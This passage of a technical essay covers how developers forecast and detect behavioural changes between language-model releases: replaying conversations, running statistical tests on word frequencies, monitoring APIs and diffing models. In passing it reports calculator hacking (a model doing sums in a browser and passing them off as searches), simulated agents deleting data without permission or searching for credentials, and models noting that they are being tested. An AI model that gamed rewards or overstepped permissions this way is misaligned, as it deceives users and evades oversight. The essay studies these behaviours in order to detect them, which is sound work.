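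The timing also weakens the evidence. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT‑5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts, which produced the results above, on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The March forecasts did not significantly beat either the old rates or the difficult prompts. With the April forecasts, replay initially beat the difficult prompts at p = 0.006, but correcting an error in the rival forecasts weakened the result to p = 0.047. The team made that correction after seeing the outcomes, so Williams and colleagues advise against treating the final result as confirmation.

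### Where the errors came from

A replay forecast can fail because users have started asking for different things or because the replay environment differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT‑5.4 answer openings from its own real conversations. Call the rate in that run S. If F is the forecast from GPT‑5.2's openings and P is GPT‑5.4's real rate, then

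$$\frac{F}{P} = \frac{F}{S} \times \frac{S}{P}$$

The model and environment are the same in F and S, so F/S measures the effect of the older openings. S and P use openings from the same period, so S/P measures the effect of the artificial environment. The forecast can be correct by luck if the two errors cancel, for example if older openings double the rate and the environment halves it.

Most of the largest errors came from the environment, including most of the error for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate answers and the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this. If they are right, developers can reduce much of the error through better engineering. Error from changes in users' conversations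 is harder to reduce, because nobody can collect future conversations in advance.

The age of the openings still matters. Those from GPT‑5.2 dated from 11 December to 31 January, while the real GPT‑5.4 answers came from 12 to 26 March. When Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates for the earlier models, the typical category's rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive deployments. The change of model made the larger difference only among the most variable categories.

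System-prompt updates during a deployment may have caused some of the weekly variation. Chance must have contributed too, since a week supplies only part of each sample. Even so, a developer who compares one week of the old model with one week of the new could easily mistake ordinary variation for the effect of a release. The results are also a reason to use the most recent openings, although a longer period covers seasonal uses better.

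### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, the form of reward hacking in which a model does a sum in the browser and passes it off as a search, first appeared with GPT‑5.1. Williams and colleagues ran their automated audit on GPT‑5.1's answers to replayed conversations from the old model, and found that the audit would have surfaced the behaviour before release. Those conversations only had to include the kinds of request that prompted GPT‑5.1 to do it, even if the old model hadn't done it in them.

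This finding is retrospective and rests on one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which in GPT‑5.1 was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in the whole study. It therefore shows little about how many other faults the audit would catch. The audit found no new kind of misalignment in GPT‑5.4's real conversations, but by the study's own threshold it can reliably detect only behaviours that occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 answers.

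Discovering a behaviour is also easier than measuring it. A few clear examples are enough to show that a model hacks its browser tool. But a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 means only three or four examples in 200,000 answers, and someone who trusted that figure for GPT‑5.4 would have concluded that the problem had almost disappeared.

### Comparing one replay with another

Replaying both models and comparing their simulated rates can reduce errors from the environment. If the environment reveals only half the cases for each model, both rates are too low, but their ratio is right. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) takes this approach, with GPT‑5.6 Sol and GPT‑5.5 both answering openings from GPT‑5.5's conversations. The replay forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and a fall of about 40% in disallowed answers on mental health.

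The ratio is reliable only if the environment distorts both models' rates equally. If a simulated browser fails and only one model reacts badly, the comparison will be biased. OpenAI therefore also checked GPT‑5.5's simulated rates against its real ones and found a median error of 1.2. It could not do the same for the forecasts it had published before GPT‑5.5's release, because it had since changed the simulation too much. To learn from past forecasts, a developer has to keep the old measurement procedure running.

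Tools make an accurate replay much harder. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. In another experiment, Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. GPT‑5.4 then tried to tell real continuations from simulated ones. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

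OpenAI used this kind of simulation before releasing its next generation of models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT‑6 Astra and GPT‑5.6 Sol continued the same 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company. A monitor flagged serious misaligned actions, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's. Astra was flagged less often overall, but more often in at least one category, searching for credentials. The simulation was less convincing than in the earlier experiment. A judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time, and Astra's reasoning referred to being tested in 9.6% of tasks.

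### Public conversations for outside auditors

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors got free access to GPT‑3.5 and GPT‑4 in return for agreeing to have their conversations published.

Forecasts from WildChat, a set of old public conversations, were less accurate than those from recent private conversations, but still useful. Across GPT‑5.1, GPT‑5.2 and GPT‑5.4, the WildChat forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for the private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An auditor could use them to decide what to investigate, but not to rank two similar models with confidence.

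Outside auditors also cannot see the models' private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge intent. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that GPT‑5.1 showed calculator hacking at a similar rate on WildChat and in real use, even though the WildChat conversations long predate the behaviour. But prediction errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to agents' tool use as for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, so the sample contains few of the situations in which those failures occur.

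A public set of prompts also lets auditors compare different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT‑5.4 Thinking judged whether each answer was misaligned in any way. The ranking of the 11 models that both methods covered almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. This could mean that auditors can learn something about serious risks from ordinary chats. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a more cautious explanation, that common faults such as made-up facts dominate both rankings. GPT‑5.4 Thinking may have favoured other OpenAI models, although using the older o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking.

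### Using replay to count words

The study tracked graded behaviours but not word counts. OpenAI writes that the method could simulate "any deployment-time model property", and word counts are among the easier properties to measure because a program can compute them without a grader or access to the model's reasoning.

The developer would have the old and new versions answer the same openings, with the same system prompts and software, and count every word in both sets of answers. Pairing the answers also shows where the versions differ. Suppose 200,000 openings produce these counts for "goblin":

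| Which version used the word | Number of openings |
|---|---|
| Both versions | 60 |
| Old version only | 10 |
| New version only | 45 |

The number of answers with the word rises from 70 to 105, a 50% increase. Many of the 60 shared cases are probably about folklore or games, where either version would use the word. The 45 new cases are worth reading first. A few disagreements will be due to chance, since the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

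A random sample contains few answers from conditions with little traffic. If a personality accounts for 2.5% of traffic, only 5,000 of the 200,000 answers will come from it. The developer can instead draw 50,000 answers from that personality and use the weights in the standardisation formula to recover the overall rate. For a new personality with no recorded conversations, the developer can attach its system prompt to conversations from other settings. That would show how the prompt changes the model's language, but not what the people who choose the personality will ask about.

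Replay could underestimate a verbal habit that becomes more likely each time the model uses it. In longer conversations, the new model continues from answers that the old model wrote. If the new model tends to repeat its own jokes, replay captures the first joke but not the repeats that would follow. In preliminary tests, Williams and colleagues found no clear benefit from simulating several turns, but they were forecasting graded behaviours, and repeated words may differ. A developer could check by simulating a few thousand complete conversations with another model playing the user.

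Outside auditors could run the same count on WildChat through a company's public interface. They would have to add the product's system prompts themselves, because a habit tied to one personality might barely appear without them. Newer models may also have been trained on WildChat, which could make their answers to its prompts less typical.

OpenAI had replayed conversations with GPT‑5.4 by 6 March, before the model's release and the second wave of complaints about goblins. The study does not mention anyone counting words in the answers. The sample included about 200,000 conversations from GPT‑5.2, of which roughly 5,000 would have used the Nerdy personality if the sample matched its usual share of traffic. If the share of Nerdy answers containing "goblin" had risen from 1 to 40 in 10,000, in line with the reported increase of nearly 40-fold, the expected count in those 5,000 answers would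 have risen from 0.5 to 20.

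## How small a change can be detected, and how many alarms are false

An increase from 0.5 to 20 expected uses is hard to miss if someone is counting the word. Many reward defects would cause smaller increases, in words nobody is tracking, and a program that checks the whole vocabulary will raise some false alarms by chance. A developer therefore needs to know how many answers it takes to detect a change of a given size, and how many of the alarms are likely to be false.

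### How many answers a comparison needs

Let p₁ be the share of the old version's answers that contain a word, and p₂ the share in the new version. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of answers needed from each version:

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The value of z_α depends on how often the developer will accept a false alarm when nothing has changed. For one word and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it is 1.96. The value of z_β depends on the power, which is the probability of detecting a real change. For a power of 90%, it is 1.28.

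At that rate, a check of 50,000 words would raise about 2,500 false alarms per release. Cutting the rate to one in a million per word lowers the expected number to 0.05 and raises z_α to 4.89. The table shows the effect of this stricter threshold for a word that initially appears in 1 of 10,000 answers.

| Rise in the word's frequency | Answers per version, testing one word | Answers per version, testing 50,000 words |
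|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8 million | 21 million |
| 100% | 320,000 | 1.1 million |
| 175% | 130,000 | 470,000 |

Searching the whole vocabulary takes only about 3.6 times as many answers as testing one word. The size of the change and the word's rarity matter much more. A word that initially appears in 1 of 100,000 answers needs ten times as many answers in every cell.

If "goblin" first appeared in 1 of 10,000 answers and a replay produced 200,000 answers per version, the 175% rise would take its count from about 20 to about 55. A test of that word alone would detect the rise about 98% of the time, but a search of 50,000 words would detect it only about 20% of the time. So it mattered a good deal that a researcher had already named the word.

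Replay can improve on these figures because both versions answer the same openings. In the earlier example, both versions used "goblin" on 60 openings, only the old one on 10, and only the new one on 45. A test that treats the two samples as unrelated gives a z-score of 35/√175, or 2.6. McNemar's test for paired data leaves out the 60 shared cases and gives 35/√55, or 4.7, just below the 4.89 required in a search of 50,000 words.

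The formula assumes independent answers, so each conversation or user should supply only one.

### Bonferroni and false-discovery control

The rate of one in a million comes from the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable overall error rate (0.05) by the number of tests (50,000). This keeps the chance of any false alarm per release at or below 5%, even when words tend to rise and fall together, but it misses many moderate changes.

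False-discovery control limits the share of alarms that are false, not the chance of having any. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks the words by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large. With m words and an acceptable false share of q, it finds the largest k for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and reports the first k words. If q is 10% and 200 of the 50,000 words pass, the cutoff is 0.0004, which is 400 times looser than Bonferroni's. On average, no more than about 20 of those 200 alarms would be false. At this cutoff, the 175% rise in the table needs about 285,000 answers per version instead of 470,000.

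The looser rule is better if a false alarm only means that someone spends a few minutes reading examples, but Bonferroni is safer if an alarm stops a release.

False-discovery control also has a weakness with new model versions, because developers change many things on purpose and each intended change that the test detects loosens the cutoff for the other words. Suppose the procedure flags 2,000 words, of which 200 are false alarms, and the developer crosses off 1,700 of the real changes as intended. Of the 300 words left, 200 are false alarms, even though the original list met its 10% limit. Developers can avoid this by choosing beforehand to test only the words they didn't mean to change.

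### When almost every difference is significant

With enough data, the opposite problem arises, and trivial changes trigger alarms. Given 100 million answers per version, a word that rises from 1% of answers to 1.007% would trigger an alarm even at the one-in-a-million cutoff, although no user would notice the change and nobody would need to repair it.

In their replay study, Williams and colleagues had GPT‑5.2 judge whether conversations looked like tests of a model. It classified 5.38% of about 300,000 real conversations as tests, compared with 5.12% of about 224,000 replayed ones. If the conversations are independent, the z-score is about 4.2, and chance would produce a gap this large only about 3 times in 100,000. Yet the gap is only about a quarter of a percentage point, and GPT‑5.2 wrote the answers in both sets.

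This comparison is a null test, which measures the apparent drift between two samples from the same model. Rarer behaviours can show much larger gaps. GPT‑5.2's reasoning mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones, a factor of 2.6. A developer comparing a new model's replayed answers with an old model's real ones would have to treat a difference of that size as possible noise.

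The easiest null test splits one batch of answers at random and compares the parts. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) did this with text from five OpenAI models and found no significant difference for any of them, with p-values from 0.23 to 0.90. But a random split measures only sampling noise, which the formulas already cover. A more useful null test keeps the model the same and varies everything else that would differ between two releases, such as the week, the users and the version of the serving software. Differences of this kind probably explain most of the gap between Rudnicka and Juzek's old and new answers from Mistral‑7B.

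Repeating the null test shows how much each statistic normally varies. If ten comparisons of the same model's outputs from different weeks give ratios from 0.8 to 1.3 for a word's frequency, a ratio of 1.2 between versions isn't worth pursuing, however small its p-value.

The developer also needs a minimum effect size, and can use the amplification formula to choose it. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, a reward uplift of 0.05 multiplies a rare word's frequency by about 1.65, so a developer who wants to detect uplifts of that size would set the minimum ratio at 1.65. If the word initially appears in 1 of 10,000 answers, detecting that increase when testing 50,000 words takes about 2.4 million answers per version.

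### Tests on whole distributions

A developer can test whether two whole sets of answers come from the same distribution, rather than run thousands of separate tests. In machine learning, researchers first used such tests mainly to detect changes in a model's inputs. *Failing Loudly* (2019), by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, compared many of these tests on image data. The best general approach was to pass the images through an already trained classifier and test whether its outputs had shifted.

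The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one numerical feature, such as answer length. For every value x, it finds the share of each version's answers at or below x, and then takes the largest gap between the two shares:

$$D = \max_x \left|F_A(x) - F_B(x)\right|$$

D is 0.06 if 40% of the old version's answers and 34% of the new version's have at most 200 words, and the gap is no larger at any other length. With n answers from each version, the usual 5% significance cutoff for D is about 1.36√(2/n), or 0.018 when n is 11,000.

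Dima and colleagues applied this test to fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. To measure its sensitivity, they mixed text from two models, text-davinci-003 and its successor gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and compared mixtures in slightly different proportions. With 11,000 texts in each sample, a test of word counts detected a 3-point difference in the proportions 97% of the time but never detected a 2-point difference. Doubling the sample size raised the detection rate for a 2-point difference to 84%, but the test still didn't detect a 1-point difference. Using all the features with a Bonferroni correction worked nearly as well as using the best single feature, so the developer doesn't have to know in advance which feature will change.

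In another experiment, Llama 3's system prompt included a sentence telling it to ignore the statement that it was the "darkest and saddest" model ever. The average sentiment of 3,000 book reviews fell from 0.584 to 0.420 on a scale from −1 to 1. The same instruction with "brightest and happiest" also lowered it, to 0.480, so the direction of a shift can be a misleading clue to its cause. The test detected both changes easily, although the individual reviews looked normal.

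Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare whole texts. It needs a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two answers. With k̄ as the average similarity between pairs of answers from the samples A and B, it is

$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}_{AA} + \bar{k}_{BB} - 2\,\bar{k}_{AB}$$

If the two models are the same, answers from different samples are on average as similar as answers from the same sample, so the result is close to zero. A program shuffles the answers between the samples many times and recalculates the result each time to find out how large it could be by chance.

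Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used a simple kernel that counts the positions where two answers have the same token. They used it to look for watermarked output and for quantization, which saves money by storing a model's numbers less precisely. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, and it could detect training on computer code even when the model was continuing Wikipedia articles.

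Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial API endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed significantly from those of Meta's published weights, some by as much as an entirely different model would.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the method has power below 20% against quantization of smaller models. It also found large distances between copies of the same model running on different software, so a positive result may come from the software rather than a change to the model. *DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative, the Rank-based Uniformity Test, which requires access to a trusted copy of the model and checks where the API's chosen tokens rank in that copy's predictions.

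A third approach is to train a classifier to tell the two samples apart and test it on new answers. If the classifier is right significantly more than half the time, the samples differ. Williams and colleagues checked their simulated coding sessions in a similar way.

### Why a rare word disappears

Tests that compare whole distributions are poor at detecting a rise in one rare word, such as "goblin". If a word goes from appearing in 1 in 10,000 answers to 2.75 in 10,000 and nothing else changes, only 0.0175% of the answers are different.

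- A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on answer length would find nothing. Even a test on the count of that word would have a D of 0.000175, which reaches the usual cutoff only with about 120 million answers per version. The two-proportion test needs 130,000.
- MMD, as defined above, is a squared distance. If a share ε of answers changes, it shrinks by a factor of ε², which is about 0.00000003 here.
- The best possible classifier would be right 50.009% of the time, because it would have to guess on nearly every answer.

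A defect that makes most answers a little longer shifts the whole distribution of answer lengths, so a few thousand answers may be enough to detect it.

A developer about to release a new version already knows that the model has changed, so a significant result from these tests adds nothing. The tests are more useful for a model that should have stayed the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

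### Monitoring over time

After release, a developer can track a statistic daily with a basic control chart, which raises an alarm when the value is more than three standard deviations from its usual average. If the daily values are independent and normally distributed, this happens by chance on 0.27% of days, or about once a year for one statistic. A dashboard with 600 comparisons would raise about 1.6 false alarms a day on average.

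A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, adds up small deviations that the basic chart ignores. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. If z_t is the deviation on day t in standard deviations, then

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

and the alarm sounds when S_t exceeds a limit h. Subtracting k, often 0.5, keeps the sum near zero while nothing has changed. After a lasting rise of one standard deviation, the sum grows by an average of 0.5 per day. A second sum does the same for falls. The table gives the standard averages for normally distributed data with k at 0.5.

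| Chart | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation | Days to detect a shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-standard-deviation limits | 370 | 44 | 2.0 |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 168 | 8.4 | 2.2 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 465 | 10.4 | 2.6 |

Suppose a product gives 100,000 answers a day and a word appears in 10 of them. The standard deviation of the daily count is about 3.2, so a rise of one standard deviation is about 32%. The CUSUM chart with h at 5 would take about ten days to detect that rise, and the basic chart about six weeks. Lowering h to 4 would detect the rise two days sooner but nearly triple the false alarms. The basic chart is slightly faster at detecting large, sudden changes.

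These figures are optimistic for a chatbot because traffic follows weekly cycles and news events. A developer can compare each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks, and set h by running the chart on data from past periods when the model did not change.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used a much stricter rule to monitor 189 endpoints for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. They compared the averages from each pair of adjacent 24-hour windows and raised an alarm only if the difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. The fixed minimum filters out trivial changes, and the comparison with recent history acts as a continuous null test.

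The rule was strict because Chauvin and colleagues had no list of true changes to check their alarms against. With a lower limit, they would have detected more changes and raised more false alarms, but they had no way to tell how many alarms were real and how many were false.

### The smallest unknown behaviour an audit would find

The calculations so far concern statistics someone chose to count. The audit in OpenAI's replay study also searched for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new kind would have to be for the audit of GPT‑5.4's real conversations to find it.

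They assumed that the audit would find any kind that occurred at least ten times in the sample of about 700,000 answers. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them. By the Bonferroni argument, each kind could then have at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The threshold is the smallest prevalence θ that satisfies

$$\sum_{k=0}^{9}\binom{N}{k}\theta^k(1-\theta)^{N-k} \le \frac{0.05}{10}$$

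For rare events, this sum depends almost entirely on the expected number of cases, Nθ. Fewer than 10 cases appear about 46% of the time when the expected number is 10, but only 0.5% of the time when it is 20. The threshold is therefore 20 in 700,000 answers, or 1 in 35,000 (0.00286%).

This figure applies to conversations collected after release, when users have already encountered the behaviour. Under the same assumptions, replaying 200,000 answers before release would give a threshold of 0.01%. In a large product, a behaviour just below the lower of the two thresholds could still occur about 28,000 times in a billion answers.

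The calculation's weakest assumption is that the audit detects everything that occurs ten times. If it detects each case independently with probability r, the threshold becomes 0.00286% divided by r. That is 0.0057% if the audit detects half the cases and 0.029% if it detects a tenth. A larger sample doesn't help if no single case looks wrong, so ten harmless mentions of goblins would probably pass the audit.

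By comparison, a search of 50,000 words needs about 1.6 million answers per version to detect a 175% rise from a prevalence of 0.00286%.

### What outsiders have detected

People outside a company usually can't see its traffic, but they can send the same prompts to its models at different times. The best-known early attempt was by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in 2023. According to Dima and colleagues, the study compared two releases each of GPT‑3.5 and GPT‑4, several months apart, and found that performance had improved on some tasks and worsened on others. OpenAI offered the releases as different versions, so the comparison showed how much an update could change, but it wasn't evidence of an unannounced update.

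Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for unannounced changes and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected models with published weights. They found none on OpenAI's endpoints, including gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which they followed from June to December 2025. When they asked some providers about earlier alarms, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed a specific change. Even a correct alarm could have come from new hardware or software rather than a new model.

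Many endpoints don't provide log probabilities, so in their 2026 follow-up Chauvin and colleagues used only the text of the replies. They looked for prompts on which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a tiny change in the model can break the tie, and one of the two tokens then stops appearing. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The provider Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, the replacement of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different 14-billion-parameter one. Two others may have been similar replacements of a DeepSeek model, but this is unconfirmed.

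Neither method shows what changed in the model's writing. Hourly checks cost less than a dollar per endpoint per year, so an outsider could run them all the time and use them to decide when to run a larger, more expensive count of words and styles.

Changes between announced versions can be large. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) had twenty models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference. On 183 randomly chosen papers, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 62% a rating on the accept side, and Opus 5.5 gave 10% such a rating. On 60 papers, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. In both comparisons, no paper moved from reject to accept.

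Guo used repeated runs as a null test. On a smaller sample of 24 papers, running the same model again moved between one and five papers across the accept threshold, depending on the model. Changing the model version moved 15 papers for Opus and 17 for Gemini. Rewording the prompt or changing the software shifted a single model's accept share by at most 25 percentage points, while the gap between versions stayed between 43 and 79 points.

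The two Opus versions ranked 57 papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73, even though the shares they accepted differed by 44 percentage points. The share of scores above a fixed cutoff can therefore change much more than the ranking does. The same could happen when a developer upgrades the model that counts policy violations or flattery, so both the scores and the share above the cutoff are worth recording.

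A case from the same year shows how hard it is to establish that a model was silently updated. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) studied an agent that learned which of 11 answering strategies GPT‑4o preferred. The main measure was how far preferences learned on one type of task carried over to another. It averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026, but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, with the same settings and the same named version of GPT‑4o. Liu concludes that a silent update is the only plausible explanation.

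OpenAI has not confirmed an update, and the evidence for one is weak. Both batches went through a third-party service, which could have changed something itself. When Liu repeated the experiment on 27 June through another service, the effect returned, with averages of about 1. A fault in the experiment's own software might also produce exactly zero in every run, and Liu discarded another GPT‑4o result with a score of zero as a data artefact. Sending a few fixed prompts to both services every day, and keeping the raw replies, would have made it much easier to tell a changed model from a changed service or a software error.

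## Finding differences that nobody listed in advance

A monitoring scheme that tracks a list of features can only find changes in those features. OpenAI counted "goblin" because a researcher had seen the word a few times. No failing evaluation or odd training curve had pointed to it, and OpenAI says that the habit "crept in subtly". A log-odds search of the whole vocabulary doesn't require anyone to notice a word first, but it still counts only words. It could easily miss that a model had begun asking users to clarify simple requests, because the model might word each question differently.

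Model diffing is the search for systematic differences between two models without listing candidates in advance. Researchers have tried asking a language model how the two models' answers differ, automatically counting how often thousands of concepts appear in those answers, and comparing the models' internal activity. These methods usually produce hypotheses, such as "the new version uses more tables", which someone then has to check.

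### Asking a language model what changed

Current pipelines of this kind descend from a system that Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024) describe in *VibeCheck*. A "vibe" is a trait on which two answers can differ, such as tone, which runs from formal to friendly. The system looks for vibes in a loop:

1. GPT‑4o reads 20 pairs of answers, five pairs at a time, and proposes traits on which the two models differ.
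2. Two cheaper models judge a separate set of pairs on each trait. Each judge sees every pair twice with the order swapped, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie.
3. The system drops traits on which the judges rarely agree or which barely separate the models.
4. A simple classifier uses the remaining traits to guess which model wrote which answer. GPT‑4o then studies the pairs that the classifier got wrong and proposes new traits.

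Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B with GPT‑4 and Claude 3 Opus on conversations from Arena. Llama was funnier, used more bold and italic type, and commented less on ethics. The traits found after three rounds of searching identified the model 80% of the time, compared with 72% for ten common traits that GPT‑4o had listed in advance. Both sets predicted which answer users preferred only about 60% of the time.

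VibeCheck also missed a serious fault, which is that ChatGPT may make up facts. This was among the observations from an earlier study in which 200 people described how ChatGPT's answers differed from human ones, and VibeCheck recovered most of the observations. An invented fact can look just like a real one, so a model that compares only the wording has little evidence that it is false. Dunlap and colleagues add that the judges are often wrong and that rerunning the system can produce different vibes.

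Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, built a pipeline that compares two models' answers to each prompt before it generalises. Both models answer 1,000 prompts from WildChat, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences within each pair of answers. A program removes the models' names from these descriptions, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" count as the same theme, and groups descriptions with similar meanings. Gemini turns each group into one hypothesis. The pipeline assigns the hypothesis to the model named in most of the group's descriptions, and discards the group if fewer than 65% of them name that model. A judge then tests the remaining hypotheses on the original pairs and on 500 new prompts.

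### Counting concepts with a sparse autoencoder

When a language model reads a text, it represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few entries from a much larger dictionary:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

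Here x is the list of activations, a holds the strengths of the dictionary entries, and x̂ is the network's reconstruction of x. The network learns the matrices W and the offsets b, and the function σ leaves most entries of a at zero. Because only a few entries can be active at once, many come to match a recognisable concept, such as mentions of dogs. Researchers call these entries features.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a sparse autoencoder to compare texts. They passed every model's answers through one reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a dictionary of 65,536 features, so they needed no access to the internals of the models that wrote the answers. A feature counts as present in an answer if it is active on at least one token. For each feature, the program subtracts its prevalence in one model's answers from its prevalence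 in the other's. It keeps up to 200 features with the largest differences above three percentage points. A language model then labels these features from examples and merges them into at most ten hypotheses.

Jiang and colleagues compared Grok‑4 with nine other frontier models on 1,000 chat prompts. Grok‑4 offered further help or invited the user to continue 46 percentage points more often than the closest rival, GPT‑5. The researchers also compared five OpenAI models, from GPT‑3.5 Turbo to GPT‑5. Each generation acknowledged trade-offs in more of its answers than the last, and from GPT‑4.1 onwards the models began offering personalised follow-ups. A developer could run the same analysis on its own releases to find slow trends.

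Jiang and colleagues compared their sparse autoencoder method with two pipelines that used only language models. Their method found larger differences on average. When they compared one model with many, a judge also confirmed more of their method's hypotheses, and it used 3.5 million tokens while the other pipelines used 25 to 28 million. In one comparison of two models, the judge confirmed its hypotheses about as often as the others', and it used 0.7 million tokens while they used 1.3 to 1.7 million. A release check usually compares two versions, so the method's main advantage there is that it uses fewer tokens.

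Jiang and colleagues used the same features to find a verbal tic that nobody had named. They searched 10,000 examples from the fine-tuning data of Tulu‑3, an open model, for prompt features that tended to occur with particular response features. Maths prompts tended to occur with a response feature for "hope", because many of the example answers contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu‑3 learned the phrase and sometimes used it on coding problems too. A language model that searched the same data did not find the link. The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the examples, so the cause was the data and not a reward.

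### The two approaches on the same answers

Kempf and colleagues ran their language-model pipeline and an adapted version of Jiang's method on the same three pairs of models. They knew what fine-tuning was meant to change in two of the pairs.

| Models compared | Language-model pipeline | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before and after training on risky financial advice | Harmful advice, much shorter answers, false information | Harmful advice, aggressive growth strategies |
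| Gemma 2 9B, before and after training to assume that the user is a woman | Shorter answers, repetition, false information | Shorter answers, repetition |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stable and preview versions | More tables and headings in the preview | More tables, headings and mathematical notation in the preview |

They scored each hypothesis on the 500 fresh prompts. For every pair of answers, the judge decided which answer showed the behaviour more strongly, or that neither did. Two numbers follow from these verdicts:

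$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\text{pairs where the judge chose an answer}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs where it chose the predicted model}}{\text{pairs where the judge chose an answer}}$$

The methods were about equally good on both measures. Average accuracy was above 87% for Qwen and Gemma, where guessing would give 50%. For Gemini it was 63% with the language-model pipeline and 72% with the sparse autoencoder. The language-model pipeline described behaviour in more general terms, and the judge usually accepted more of its hypotheses on the original data. The sparse autoencoder was better at details. For one change in Gemini, the language-model pipeline produced the description that the preview "uses tables", while the sparse autoencoder identified the pipe and hyphen characters that make up a table.

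Direct counts confirmed several of the findings. The preview version of Gemini used tables in 13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%, and equations in 11.1%, up from 5.2%. The fine-tuned Qwen's answers averaged 68 tokens, down from 496. Only the language-model pipeline reported this drop, though any length counter would also have caught it.

Neither method found Gemma's assumption that the user is a woman. Kempf and colleagues confirmed that Gemma makes this assumption when asked, for example, what to wear to a wedding. They then found that only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts were likely to bring it out. Even on those, with 200 answers per prompt from each model, both models made the assumption less than 7% of the time, with no significant difference between them. The judge was also unreliable, giving opposite verdicts on two answers that both used the phrase "especially for women", but a better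 pipeline would not have helped much because the prompts rarely brought the behaviour out.

The frequency and accuracy scores do not account for differences that a method missed. Researchers can measure these misses only when they planted the difference themselves, and here each method found one of the two planted behaviours.

### Testing hypotheses on fresh prompts

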